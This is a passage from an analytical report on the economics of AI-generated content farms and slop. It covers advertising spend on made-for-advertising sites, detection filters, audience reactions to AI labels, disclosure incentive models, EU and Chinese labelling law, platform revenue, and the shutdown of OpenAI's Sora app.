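The first figure covers the open web, while the later ones also include television streamed over the internet, which has no MFA websites. Television took 45.6% of spending in the third quarter of 2025. Without it, the MFA share was 0.7% instead of 0.5%, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025), so the fall from 15% is real, at least for the companies that take part. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that in mid-2025 the median advertiser spent 0.8% on MFA sites, but some still spent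 up to 28.7%.

The rise to 1.1% in early 2026 is harder to interpret, and one quarter isn't enough to establish a trend. The ANA attributes part of the rise to AI slop. But the number of advertisers supplying data nearly doubled that quarter, and the newcomers may have had more MFA sites in their campaigns. Advertising prices also fell, which should have made arbitrage less profitable.

The 1.1% figure understates the problem because the ANA subtracts losses in order: fees, bots, adverts that software can't measure, adverts that nobody could see, and finally MFA. Only 44.4% of the money remains by the last step, so MFA sites took about 2.5% of the spending that had passed every other check. TAG says slop's 1.3% to 2.4% is on a par with MFA's 1.1%, but these are shares of different totals.

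### Lists and filters

Spending on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites began to fall when the companies that run the auctions started removing them. In the summer of 2023, Sharethrough, a supply-side platform, excluded MFA sites from its ready-made packages of advertising space, where they had made up 9% of what was offered. DoubleVerify began selling a filter that September, shortly before the ANA and three other trade bodies agreed on a definition of MFA. Teads, another seller of advertising space, said in March 2024 that it was free of MFA sites. Each company could remove a site for hundreds of advertisers at once, which is far more efficient than asking each advertiser to find it.

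MFA sites were also fairly easy to identify, because software can count the adverts on a page and estimate how many visitors the site bought. Most slop sites use the same methods, so advertisers that block MFA sites also block most slop. The 12% of slop outside the MFA category is harder to identify because it may have fewer adverts or get visitors without paying for them.

Advertisers can also use exclusion lists to keep their adverts off named sites, but these lists don't block new sites until someone adds them. DeepSee's list of made-for-advertising (MFA) and slop domains grew from 17,124 in June 2024 to 108,270 in May 2025, or by about 8,300 a month, according to ExchangeWire's *The Slop Web* (2025). If a farm makes a profit of 1 cent per bought visit, it recovers the price of a new $10 domain after 1,000 visits. If the domain is added to the list after a month, the farm needs about 33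 visits a day to recover that price in time.

An inclusion list, by contrast, allows adverts only on sites that someone has approved, so a new farm gets none until it is approved, however many domains it registers. ANA credits these lists, along with better detection, for the fall in MFA spending in 2025. The lists also hurt small, honest publishers, who are as unknown to the people compiling them as a farm is. Many advertisers also buy through private marketplaces, auctions in which publishers offer their slots only to invited buyers. These accounted for 65.2% of web and app spending in the third quarter of 2025, down from 67.9% the quarter before.

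Slop filters classify a site or page before the advertiser bids. DoubleVerify offers one on more than 30 buying platforms. Its rival Integral Ad Science made one generally available in May 2026, but it then covered only English text on the open web, according to PPC Land. Integral Ad Science says adverts on sites that aren't slop had a 49% higher success rate. If buyers could see that difference on individual sites, they would have good reason to bid less on slop.

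These filters have to keep up with new models. He and Govindan found that their free detector missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. In a separate test, a commercial detector from Pangram Labs correctly classified all 1,320 pages, including pages from Wix's new site builder that the free detector had missed. But checking those pages cost about $100, or more than $1 per site at 15 pages each, compared with about 0.3 cents per site for the free detector.

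At $1 a site, checking 50,000 sites costs $50,000. That is a lot for one advertiser, but a verification company that sells the results to 1,000 advertisers can cover it by charging each of them $50. So it makes more sense for advertisers to buy detection as a service than to each do their own.

### Why single advertisers rarely check

The companies in ANA's sample spent an average of about $1 million each on web adverts in the first quarter of 2026. At the shares TAG found, between $13,000 and $25,000 of that went to slop. If an advertiser paid someone $25 an hour to spend two minutes looking at each of the 50,000 sites and apps where its adverts appear, the work would take nearly 1,700 hours and cost about $42,000, which is more than it could save. Avoiding slop would also save less than the amount spent on it, because a person reading about houseplants on a content farm may still buy the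 shoes advertised there.

Adverts on AI-made sites rarely embarrass the advertiser. Sites about harmless subjects such as recipes and hairstyles can pass the brand-safety checks that keep adverts away from violence or hatred. ANA found that 99.1% of spending went to low-risk pages, yet some money in that market was still reaching content farms.

Advertisers who want to check where their ads ran can have trouble getting the records. In the third quarter of 2025, 39 advertisers in the ANA's programme had asked their suppliers for data on each ad showing they had bought, and only 21 had received it with permission to use it in the study. Intermediaries also have a mixed incentive to remove content farms. Supply-side platforms kept about 12% of spending in early 2026, and they earn that fee on farms as well as newspapers. A platform that removes farms loses some income, and gains only if cleaner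 ad space attracts more buyers.

Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, studied misinformation websites, but advertising money reaches AI-made sites by the same route. Among the 100 most active advertisers in each year from 2019 to 2021, 79.8% of those that used automated advertising platforms in a given week appeared on a misinformation site that week, compared with 7.74% of those that didn't. Most company decision-makers surveyed didn't know that their company's adverts appeared on such sites, though they strongly preferred to avoid them.

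More than half of marketers surveyed for DoubleVerify's *Global Study* (2026) said they were concerned about adverts appearing beside low-quality AI content. But DoubleVerify sells services meant to address this problem, as do most of the organisations that measure it. DeepSee and Mobian sell the kind of classification they provided for the July analysis. The analysis recommends that publishers obtain an ethical AI certificate from the Alliance for Audited Media, which promoted the advice the next day in *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study* (2026).

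These interests are a reason to exaggerate the figure, so a share as low as 1.3% to 2.4% is fairly believable. The finding that ordinary checks fail deserves more scepticism, because it gives advertisers a reason to buy new checks.

Advertisers have been effective against MFA sites when acting together. Spending on the sites in the ANA's sample fell by more than 90% in about two years, without any new law or platform ban on the content. The drop came after a trade body had measured the loss and intermediaries could block the sites cheaply for everyone. But the number of sites kept growing, as DeepSee's list shows, and the farms could still sell ad space to advertisers who used no filter.

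Customers could push advertisers to act. Ahmad and colleagues offered 4,039 Americans a gift card from a company of their choice, then told some of them that the company's adverts had recently appeared on misinformation websites. About 17% of those who were told changed their choice, compared with about 4% of those who weren't. But the participants learned about the adverts from the researchers. A visitor who sees a shoe advert on a content farm can't tell whether the shoe company chose the page, and the company's other customers never see the page.

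## Why audience dislike has weak effects

Audience dislike can reduce a producer's income if people view less (lowering V) or if advertisers and platforms pay less in response (lowering r). Surveys find a lot of dislike, but it shows up much less in what people watch, read and pay for.

### What people say

Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, whom Pew had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew asked them to imagine learning that AI had made something they liked, and to say whether they would like it more, like it less or feel the same.

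| What AI made | Would like it less | View wouldn't change |
|---|---|---|
| A news article | 56% | 36% |
| A painting | 49% | 48% |
| A song | 38% | 58% |

Young adults minded most. Of those under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over.

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov asked about 2,000 people online in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) how comfortable they were with AI in journalism. On average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 43% with news made by a person with some AI help, and 62% with news made entirely by people. Online panels over-represent educated and politically active people, but that is unlikely to explain the 50-point gap between news made entirely by AI and news made entirely by people.

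Social media users are even more critical. CNET's *Half of US Adults Who Use Social Media Want Better Labels* describes a survey of 2,443 of them, 94% of whom thought they came across content that AI had made or altered. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt AI content, raising brand trust stakes*, only 11% found such content useful or entertaining, and 21% wanted social networks to ban it. In a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 49% of Americans had a negative view of businesses using AI to make adverts, and 19% had a positive one.

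Survey answers about AI-generated content depend partly on what the question brings to mind. Pew asked people about learning that a song they already liked was made by AI, and most said they would still like it. CNET asked about AI-generated content on social media in general, which probably made people think of the worst examples. Neither survey recorded what people did when they came across such content.

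### Whether people can tell

Viewers can't avoid AI-generated content unless they recognise it. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey reported by Futurism, 76% of respondents said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

Other polls find more confidence. In Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*, 71% of 1,000 American adults were at least somewhat confident, though only 11% were completely confident. The Nation (2026) reports that most Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident that they could recognise generated images and videos. But people who wrongly believe they can spot generated content have less reason to ask for labels.

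The best-known test of whether people can recognize AI-generated content comes from the music service Deezer (2025). In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them which were fully AI-generated. Two were. All three tracks were rock music, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Deezer reported that 97% of the listeners failed the test.

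Deezer didn't explain what counted as failing, but it probably meant getting at least one track wrong. Someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight, so 87.5% of guessers would fail. The listeners did worse, so unless Ipsos also let them answer "don't know", something about these tracks must have misled them. The test is good evidence that most people can't reliably recognise generated rock songs, but three tracks are too few to show how they would do with other music.

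People often like AI-generated work when they don't know its source. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) review studies in which people tended to prefer AI-made pictures to human-made ones when nobody told them which was which. In a poetry study they cite, readers rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, but gave higher ratings to poems that AI had actually written.

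Some of the dislike also falls on authors who wrote every word themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, points out that readers on Amazon can suspect any book of being AI-generated, because they have no way to check who wrote it. These authors can therefore lose readers too.

### What happens when people know

Researchers can isolate the effect of an AI label by showing everyone the same item and changing only what they say about its origin. People consistently respond less favorably when told that AI was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label credited AI. It also cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust even among those who had already suspected it. PsyPost's *People consistently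 devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes experiments with stories and poems by ChatGPT. Changing the style, emotional tone or characters, which included aliens, animals and robots, did not consistently reduce the penalty for work credited to AI.

Abel and Johnson tested whether lower opinions also change behaviour. They recruited 654 Americans and had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half the participants believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that AI had. Everyone read the first part, which broke off as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment.

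To read the ending, participants had to say how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave up that amount and read on. Offering less than the ending was worth to them could only lower participants' chance of reading it, so they had good reason to answer honestly.

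| Measure | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| Rating of the story | 0.28 standard deviations lower with the AI label |
| Money offered | 0.2 cents (1.1%) |
| Work offered | 0.04 minutes (1.7%) |
| Time spent reading | about 2% shorter with the AI label |

Only the difference in ratings was statistically significant. Even the 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower but offered about the same amount in both groups.

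The participants made their offers halfway through the story, when many must have wanted to know how it ended. A label could matter more in a feed, where people decide within a second or two whether to start reading. The experiment also can't show whether readers would come back for a second AI story.

Labels have changed behaviour in other settings. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, cite an experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues in which customers responded to a chatbot as they did to human sales staff until they learned it was a chatbot. Purchases then fell significantly. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, a study of social media labels, cite two recent papers in which engagement fell for labelled posts.

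Other studies find little change. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which labels that only disclosed AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, while labels warning that a post might mislead did more to discourage sharing. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (2025) states its finding in its title. The evidence suggests that a label reliably lowers people's opinion of an item but only sometimes changes what they do. The change in behavior is probably largest where an item's value depends on its source, as with news or sales advice, and smallest with entertainment.

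### How disliked content still earns money

Producers often get paid before the viewer has formed an opinion. Someone who realises after ten seconds that a video of a rescued puppy is AI-generated has already passed the five seconds that TikTok and Facebook require for a paid view. Their dislike can only reduce later views, and the next such video may come from another account. An angry comment can even help a reel, because Instagram counts comments when it tests one.

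Each disliked item also takes very little of the viewer's time. Suppose someone scrolls through 100 Shorts a day, of which 21 are AI-generated, the share that Kapwing found on its new account. If each takes three seconds to recognise and skip, the viewer loses 63 seconds a day. Leaving YouTube would avoid that loss, but the viewer would also give up the other 79 clips and every channel they follow. Most people will put up with a minute of rubbish to keep those, even though their complaints about it may be sincere.

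Viewers who dislike a page on a free site can't stop paying for it, as cheated shoppers would, because the money comes from advertisers, who rarely know which pages they are paying for. Paid subscriptions only partly change this, since a music subscriber pays the same monthly fee whichever songs play.

Finally, some people enjoy the material. Emily Thorson, a political scientist quoted by the Maxwell School, says that people who use a video platform purely for fun judge a clip only by whether it is entertaining. They may object more if they came to learn something or to meet other people. Garilao's kitten videos had nearly 500 million views, and people willingly watched Fruit Love Island, a generated video series, in 2026. Some people are also curious. In Deezer's survey, 66% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully generated song at least once.

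A producer doesn't need the average viewer's approval. If 11% of a platform's billion users like generated clips, that is 110 million people, and the recommendation system directs the clips to them. Similarly, Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* reports that only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, yet the share who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. The people who use chatbots for news may be mostly the ones who trust them.

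### Markets with hidden quality

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who stop selling. The average quality of the remaining cars falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

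Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies this argument to generated work. If λ is the share of careful human work in the market, q<sub>H</sub> its value and q<sub>L</sub> the value of quick generated work, buyers who can't tell them apart pay the average:

average price = λ × q<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ) × q<sub>L</sub>

Suppose a careful guidebook is worth $10 to a reader and costs $5 a copy to produce, including the author's time. A generated one is worth $2 and costs 5 cents. If readers can't tell them apart and half the guidebooks are careful, the price is $6 and careful authors make a profit. If more generated books appear and the careful share falls to 30%, the price drops to $4.40 and careful authors lose money on every copy. They stop writing, and the price falls towards $2.

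Buyers could prevent this by checking. In Cao's model, checking is worthwhile only if:

g × (q<sub>H</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>) ≥ cost of checking

Here g measures how reliably a check tells the two kinds apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. If g is 0.5, checking the guidebook is worth up to $4. But if a careful free article is worth only 5 cents more to the reader than a generated one, checking is worth 2.5 cents, or six seconds for someone who values their time at $15 an hour.

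Akerlof argued that bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't judge quality. This fits paid books well, because readers usually buy them before reading them. It also fits advertising, because advertisers who can't tell a content farm from a newspaper pay similar prices for both, and the newspaper can't cover its reporters' wages. Akerlof noted that sellers respond to hidden quality with guarantees and brand names. Lists of approved websites and invitation-only auctions serve much the same purpose for advertisers.

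The used-car argument fits free content less well. Readers of free articles can't offer a lower price when average quality falls. They can only read less, and the ranking system decides much of what they see. Careful publishers lose income mainly because generated pages take some of their readers. Viewers also soon learn whether they enjoy a clip, so only its origin stays hidden. Unlike a used-car buyer, who sees one car at a time, a platform can track how millions of people react to each clip, though it judges those reactions largely by watch time.

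Cao's assumption that human work is worth more is also doubtful for pictures and short poems, given the blind comparisons. The assumption is more plausible for news and health advice, where readers may never discover the mistakes.

Labels would tell audiences which content is AI-generated, but they wouldn't necessarily change what producers earn. Cao notes that YouTube says disclosing AI use doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money, and that Spotify doesn't rank songs lower for responsibly disclosing AI use. The platforms still pay for attention whether or not the content is AI-generated, so a label reduces a producer's income only if audiences respond by avoiding the content.

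### When producers admit to using AI

Software misses many generated items, so platforms also ask producers to disclose them. Wu and colleagues work out when a producer would comply. In their model, an item's revenue depends on its quality, and the platform keeps a share t as commission. A producer can make an item by hand, generate it and say so, or generate it and hide the fact:

- By hand: (1 − t) − c
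- Disclose: (1 − t) × f × v − δ × c
- Hide: (1 − t) × [d × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − d) × v] − δ × c

A handmade item has a quality of 1 and costs c to make. A generated item has quality v and costs a fraction δ of c. Viewers who learn that an item is generated discount it to a fraction f of its value. This fraction ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the audience, and might be high for fans of kitten clips and low for readers of medical advice. The platform catches hidden AI use with probability d and then imposes a penalty p. Viewers also trust a producer less after such a discovery, which multiplies the remaining value by k.

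Suppose a handmade video earns $10 and costs $5, while a generated video of the same quality costs 50 cents. The platform keeps 30%, catches 60% of hidden AI use and deducts $3 of revenue each time, and discovery reduces the remaining value by a further 20%. The producer's profit then depends on the audience:

| Value that survives the label (f) | By hand | Hide | Disclose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
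| 20% | $2.00 | $1.71 | $0.90 | By hand |
| 35% | $2.00 | $2.22 | $1.95 | Hide |
| 60% | $2.00 | $3.06 | $3.70 | Disclose |

Producers disclose when their audience doesn't much mind AI content. Hiding is most profitable when f is between about 29% and 42%, where a label would hurt the producer substantially but the chance of escaping detection still makes using AI worthwhile. If the penalty rose to about $3.60, hiding would never be the most profitable choice. Producers with an f below about 36% would make their content by hand, and the rest would disclose.

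If audiences are spread evenly between the two extremes, the platform earns an average of $2.38 a video under this rule, compared with $2.10 if it has no disclosure rule and only labels what its software detects. Producers' average profit falls from $4.40 to $3.45. Wu and colleagues show that producers as a group always lose from a disclosure rule.

The platform stops gaining from the labelling rule when AI gets good enough. In the example, once an unlabelled generated video would earn more than about $12.10, the platform does better without the rule, because the label puts people off videos that are better than the handmade ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform gains from the rule only when AI's quality and cost saving are both moderate. As quality rises, the most profitable penalty goes from strict to moderate to none.

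The model assumes that every producer could make the video by hand, which isn't true of many people who mass-produce clips. If a producer has no handmade option and their videos keep 20% of their value when labeled as AI (f = 20%), they would hide the AI use and make $1.71 per video. They would still make 90 cents if they had to disclose it. The label would have to destroy about 93% of a video's value before one that cost 50 cents to make lost money.

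The model also treats the loss of engagement as given, while the experiments suggest that it is often small. If the 2% drop in reading time that Abel and Johnson found is typical, f is about 98%, and dislike would barely reduce a producer's income even with perfect labels. Producers with a low f would lose more from disclosure, so they have the strongest reason to hide their use of AI. Each producer in the model also makes only one item, whereas a content farm can spread the risk of penalties over many accounts.

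### What the law requires

In the European Union, the labelling duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026:

- Companies that provide generative AI systems must add a machine-readable mark to everything the systems produce, such as metadata or an invisible watermark. Systems already on the market had four extra months, until 2 December.
- Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic.
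- Publishers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

People acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity are exempt from the visible labelling duties. Someone who posts clips to collect payouts probably isn't, but much AI slop doesn't require a visible label anyway. Viewers won't mistake a video of a spider turning into a giraffe for a real event, and an article about houseplants is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest. Such items need only the machine-readable mark, which viewers can't see.

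A different law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to society, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to do this. Rijsbosch and colleagues interpret the markings as a clear expectation rather than a direct obligation.

China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. Companies that offer generation tools must add both labels that people can notice and hidden marks in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden marks and tell viewers when they find one, and users who post generated content must declare it. The rules cover ordinary slop as well as deepfakes.

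The European evidence is recent and mostly about how many items get a label. In the summer of 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The content carried standard machine-readable marks, but the platforms labelled only 61% of it. They also commonly removed the marks after upload, so anyone who copied the file would get an unmarked version. Platforms had labelled 33% of the posts on sensitive subjects that experts had identified as deepfakes. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

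Labelling may be improving. An earlier test in 2026 by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that YouTube labelled about half of generated uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different tools and platforms, so the higher figure in the later one doesn't prove progress. The law can't yet explain much of any improvement, because the later test took place around the time the legal duties began and existing AI systems still had months to comply.

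Partial labelling can also mislead people about which claims are true. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on generated images made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more doubtful of true claims whose images had labels. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier study of labels on news did not find that they made unlabelled false claims more believable, so the effect may depend on the design. Where the effect occurs, producers who hide their AI use benefit when others disclose theirs.

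AI labels can only affect people who see them. In a Reuters Institute survey, only 19% of respondents said they see such labels on news every day, although 77% use news daily.

Even fairly thorough labelling might not deter producers. In Deezer's survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully generated song without listening. If they all did so and a service labelled 61% of such songs, plays of generated songs would fall by about 24%. At $1 per thousand plays, a song that costs 8 cents to generate would then have to reach about 106 people to break even, instead of 80.

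## What platforms gain and lose from generated content

Generated content costs a platform very little to accept, because someone else usually pays to make it. How much the platform earns from it depends on whether it leads people to spend more time there. Some of the losses take months or years to appear.

### What platforms gain

The largest possible gain for platforms is more time to show adverts. According to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), adverts in Meta's apps brought in about $55 billion of the company's $56.3 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about $15 for each of its 3.56 billion daily users. Meta showed 19% more adverts than a year earlier and charged 12% more for them.

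Extra uploads alone don't increase the time people spend watching. If a viewer watches a generated clip instead of one by a human creator, the platform shows the same adverts and earns the same money, so it gains only if the viewer stays longer. A platform can also get people to watch more by ranking its existing items better. Meta's *2026* (2026), a review of how AI affects the company's business, credits better ranking with a 7% rise in views of Facebook posts and videos in the last quarter of 2025.

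Platforms also take a commission on what creators earn. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) gives 30% to 45% as typical of companies such as Meta and YouTube. YouTube keeps 55% on Shorts, so when a creator receives 20 cents per thousand views, YouTube keeps about 24 cents. On the 63 billion views in Kapwing's study, that would come to about $15 million, though without those videos people would have spent much of that time watching something else on YouTube.

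YouTube may keep the whole 44 cents when a channel doesn't yet qualify for payment. If a generated clip from an unpaid channel replaces a human-made clip from a paid one, the platform's income from those views rises by about 80%. Likewise, a platform loses no advertising money by demonetising slop but leaving it online.

Some platforms also sell the tools that make the content. Google owns YouTube and charges developers for Veo, so it can earn money when someone makes a clip and again when someone watches it. Ten seconds of video with sound from Veo 3.1 Lite costs 50 cents, as much as YouTube keeps from about 2,000 views of a Short. Most clips get fewer views than that, so Google may take in more from selling the tool than from showing the clip, although the 50 cents also has to cover the computing. Meta released its own generators in July 2026 (*Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*).

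### What they lose, and when

Storage is the smallest cost. Suppose a clip takes up 100 megabytes in all its copies, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Storing a million clips that nobody watches would then cost $2,000 a month. Paying a person $15 an hour to spend half a minute checking each clip would cost 12.5 cents a clip, or $125,000 for the million, and YouTube would need about 500 Shorts views per clip to earn that back. A platform therefore has good reason to leave most of the checking to software.

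Generated content can cause platforms legal and reputational trouble within days. Meta launched its Muse Image model with an Instagram feature that let people generate pictures from other users' public accounts by default. *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026) reports that actors, their union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA objected, and Meta withdrew the feature after three days. *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it had "missed the mark". The complaint was about consent rather than poor quality, and it came from organisations with lawyers and publicists, whereas viewers who are merely bored by bad clips have no such organisation to represent them.

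Users who drift away are much harder to measure than extra time spent in an app. At $15 a user, losing an average of 1% of its daily users would cost Meta about $550 million a quarter. Getting everyone to spend 1% more time in its apps would bring in roughly the same amount, if the number of adverts rose in proportion. Meta could detect the extra time within days by showing a new feed to some users and comparing them with the rest, but a user who tires of the feed may take a year to leave and rarely explains why.

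Even a long experiment would miss part of the loss, because both groups of users share one platform. If good creators give up, the feed gets worse for both groups, so comparing them would not reveal that decline.

Advertisers could react faster. But the concern marketers expressed in DoubleVerify's survey doesn't reduce a platform's revenue until they bid less, and Meta's ad prices rose by 12%. Prices might have risen further without the slop, but nobody outside the company can tell.

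Human creators who lose viewers may leave. Chaimanowong cites a study of Pixiv, a site where artists share their drawings, in which generative AI reduced the attention human creators received, with the largest losses among those who didn't adopt it. Others may stay but put in less work, because an AI tool can train on a careful creator's work or look it up, which gives rivals who use the tool some of the benefit (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026, *Content Creation with Spillovers*).

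Suppose the platform divides attention in proportion to quality. A careful creator can make work of quality 10 with full effort or 5 with half the effort, and a rival makes work of quality 5. If the rival's tool draws on the careful creator's work, the rival's quality rises to 8 when the creator makes a full effort and 6.5 when the creator makes half of one. The careful creator's share of attention is then:

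| | Half effort | Full effort | Gain from the extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has no such tool | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Rival's tool draws on the work | 43% | 56% | 12 points |

If a creator needs a gain of 15 points of attention to justify the extra effort, they will make that effort in the first case but not in the second. The platform loses good work without losing any accounts, so its count of active creators would not reflect the loss.

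Ohayon and colleagues propose that the platform set a maximum share for each creator in advance and pay out more of it the better that creator's own work is. A rival's improvement then doesn't reduce a careful creator's pay. The paper is purely theoretical, and the platform would have to measure quality, for which watch time is a poor measure.

### Whether funding decides conduct

Some services restrict slop and others tolerate it, perhaps because they earn money in different ways. A music subscription service collects the same monthly fee however much people listen and pays musicians from a fixed royalty pool, so slop takes money from musicians without bringing in any more. A service funded by adverts earns something from every view, so it has less reason to restrict slop.

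Platforms have weaker incentives than they appear to, both to remove generated content and to host it. A music subscription service pays out the same total in royalties whoever receives them, so junk tracks don't reduce what it keeps. Musicians and record companies lose income, but the service has a financial reason to act only if they can threaten to withdraw their music or if subscribers start to cancel. On an advert-funded service, a view of a generated clip usually replaces a view of something else, so it adds far less advertising income than it appears to.

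Some advert-funded platforms also restrict slop. YouTube has payment rules against mass-produced videos, and X, which sells both adverts and subscriptions, won't pay for automated posts. Meta, which gets about 98% of its revenue from adverts, says Instagram raised the share of original content in the United States by 10 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025. According to Social Media Today, original posts then made up 75% of Instagram's recommendations.

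The Instagram figure is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a generated video can be "original" too. The change hurts people who repost other people's videos, but it does little to someone who generates 20 new ones a day.

OpenAI earned money mainly from subscriptions, yet in 2025 it launched a feed of generated video. Funding affects a company's choices, but so does the power of the people harmed by junk. A record company can withdraw its whole catalogue from a platform at once, while a viewer who dislikes a clip can take away only a few cents of advertising.

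### Sora and Vibes

Sora was OpenAI's app for making and sharing short generated videos, which could feature users and their friends. It launched at the end of September 2025. Quartz reports that it was aimed at people who watch short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Meta's apps, and potentially at the advertising money that comes with them. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that it topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

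Interest in Sora faded within months. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* cites estimates by the research firm Appfigures that downloads fell from 3.2 million in November to 1.2 million in January, bringing the total to about 9.6 million. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, users peaked at about 1 million, then fell to about 500,000 and never recovered. The lower figure is equal to about one user for every 19 downloads.

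Few people paid for Sora. ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success* puts spending inside the app at $1.4 million by the end of January, or about 15 cents per download. This understates what Sora earned because it leaves out people who used it through ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 or $200 a month, as *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes.

Estimates of what Sora cost differ widely. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Is Reportedly Burning a Ludicrous Amount of Cash on Sora* that Forbes put it at about $15 million a day in autumn 2025, based on an analyst's figure of $1.30 for a ten-second clip. The Wall Street Journal put it at about $1 million a day. The lower figure is more believable because Forbes, working from outside the company, had to guess chip prices and how many videos people made. Even at $1 million a day, the $367,000 that users spent in the app in January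 would have covered only about nine hours of costs.

OpenAI gave Sora users up to 30 free videos a day and charged $4 for about ten more. If each cost $1.30 to make, OpenAI lost about 90 cents on every extra video it sold. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable" in October.

Adverts would not have closed the gap, because OpenAI paid for both the making and the showing of every clip. On YouTube, the uploader pays the first cost. A rough calculation for Sora, at half a million users and $1 million a day, is as follows:

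- Cost per user: $1,000,000 / 500,000 = $2 a day, enough for about 1.5 clips at $1.30
- Advertising income, at the rate for Shorts before any payment to creators: 44 cents per thousand views
- Views needed to cover the $2: about 4,500 per user per day
- Time needed at ten seconds a clip: more than 12 hours

Even at the cheapest current price for generated video, 23 cents for ten seconds, each user would still have to watch for about two hours a day to cover the cost of the same 1.5 clips. A feed in which most of the audience also makes videos would need much cheaper generation. The alternative is a small number of makers with a large audience, which is how YouTube and TikTok work.

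OpenAI announced the closure of its Sora app on 24 March 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the app's closing date, a little under seven months after its launch. A licensing deal with Disney, which was to cover more than 200 characters and bring a $1 billion investment, ended before any money changed hands.

The falling audience was only part of the reason. Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI wanted it for coding tools and business customers, where it faced strong competition from Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) also cites the legal risk from unauthorised videos of public figures. The Decoder mentions a worry inside OpenAI that low-quality videos could damage its brand. An advert-funded platform has the same worry, but it doesn't pay to make the videos.

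There are several explanations for why users left Sora. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says OpenAI's limits on videos of celebrities reduced interest. Fast Company Middle East's *Sora never understood what makes social media work* argues that social media depends on at least a pretence of reality, which a feed of invented scenes can't offer. The investment-research company Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) points out that people watched AI videos mainly on Instagram and TikTok, where their audiences already were.

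If Sacra is right, Sora's failure shows little about demand for generated clips in general. People will watch them mixed in with other content, as Garilao's kitten videos show, but few wanted an app with nothing else. Some evidence goes against Sacra's explanation, though. Sherwood News found that popular accounts reposting Sora clips elsewhere had stopped after a few weeks, so the novelty may have worn off on other platforms too.

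Meta's version is Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos launched in autumn 2025. Dorn (2025) asks in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether TikTok's format can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. Meta reported that people made three times as much media with its AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier, but Social Media Today notes that the Vibes launch skews the comparison. Sora also had many people making videos, and Meta's figure doesn't measure how many people watched the media or how much money it earned.

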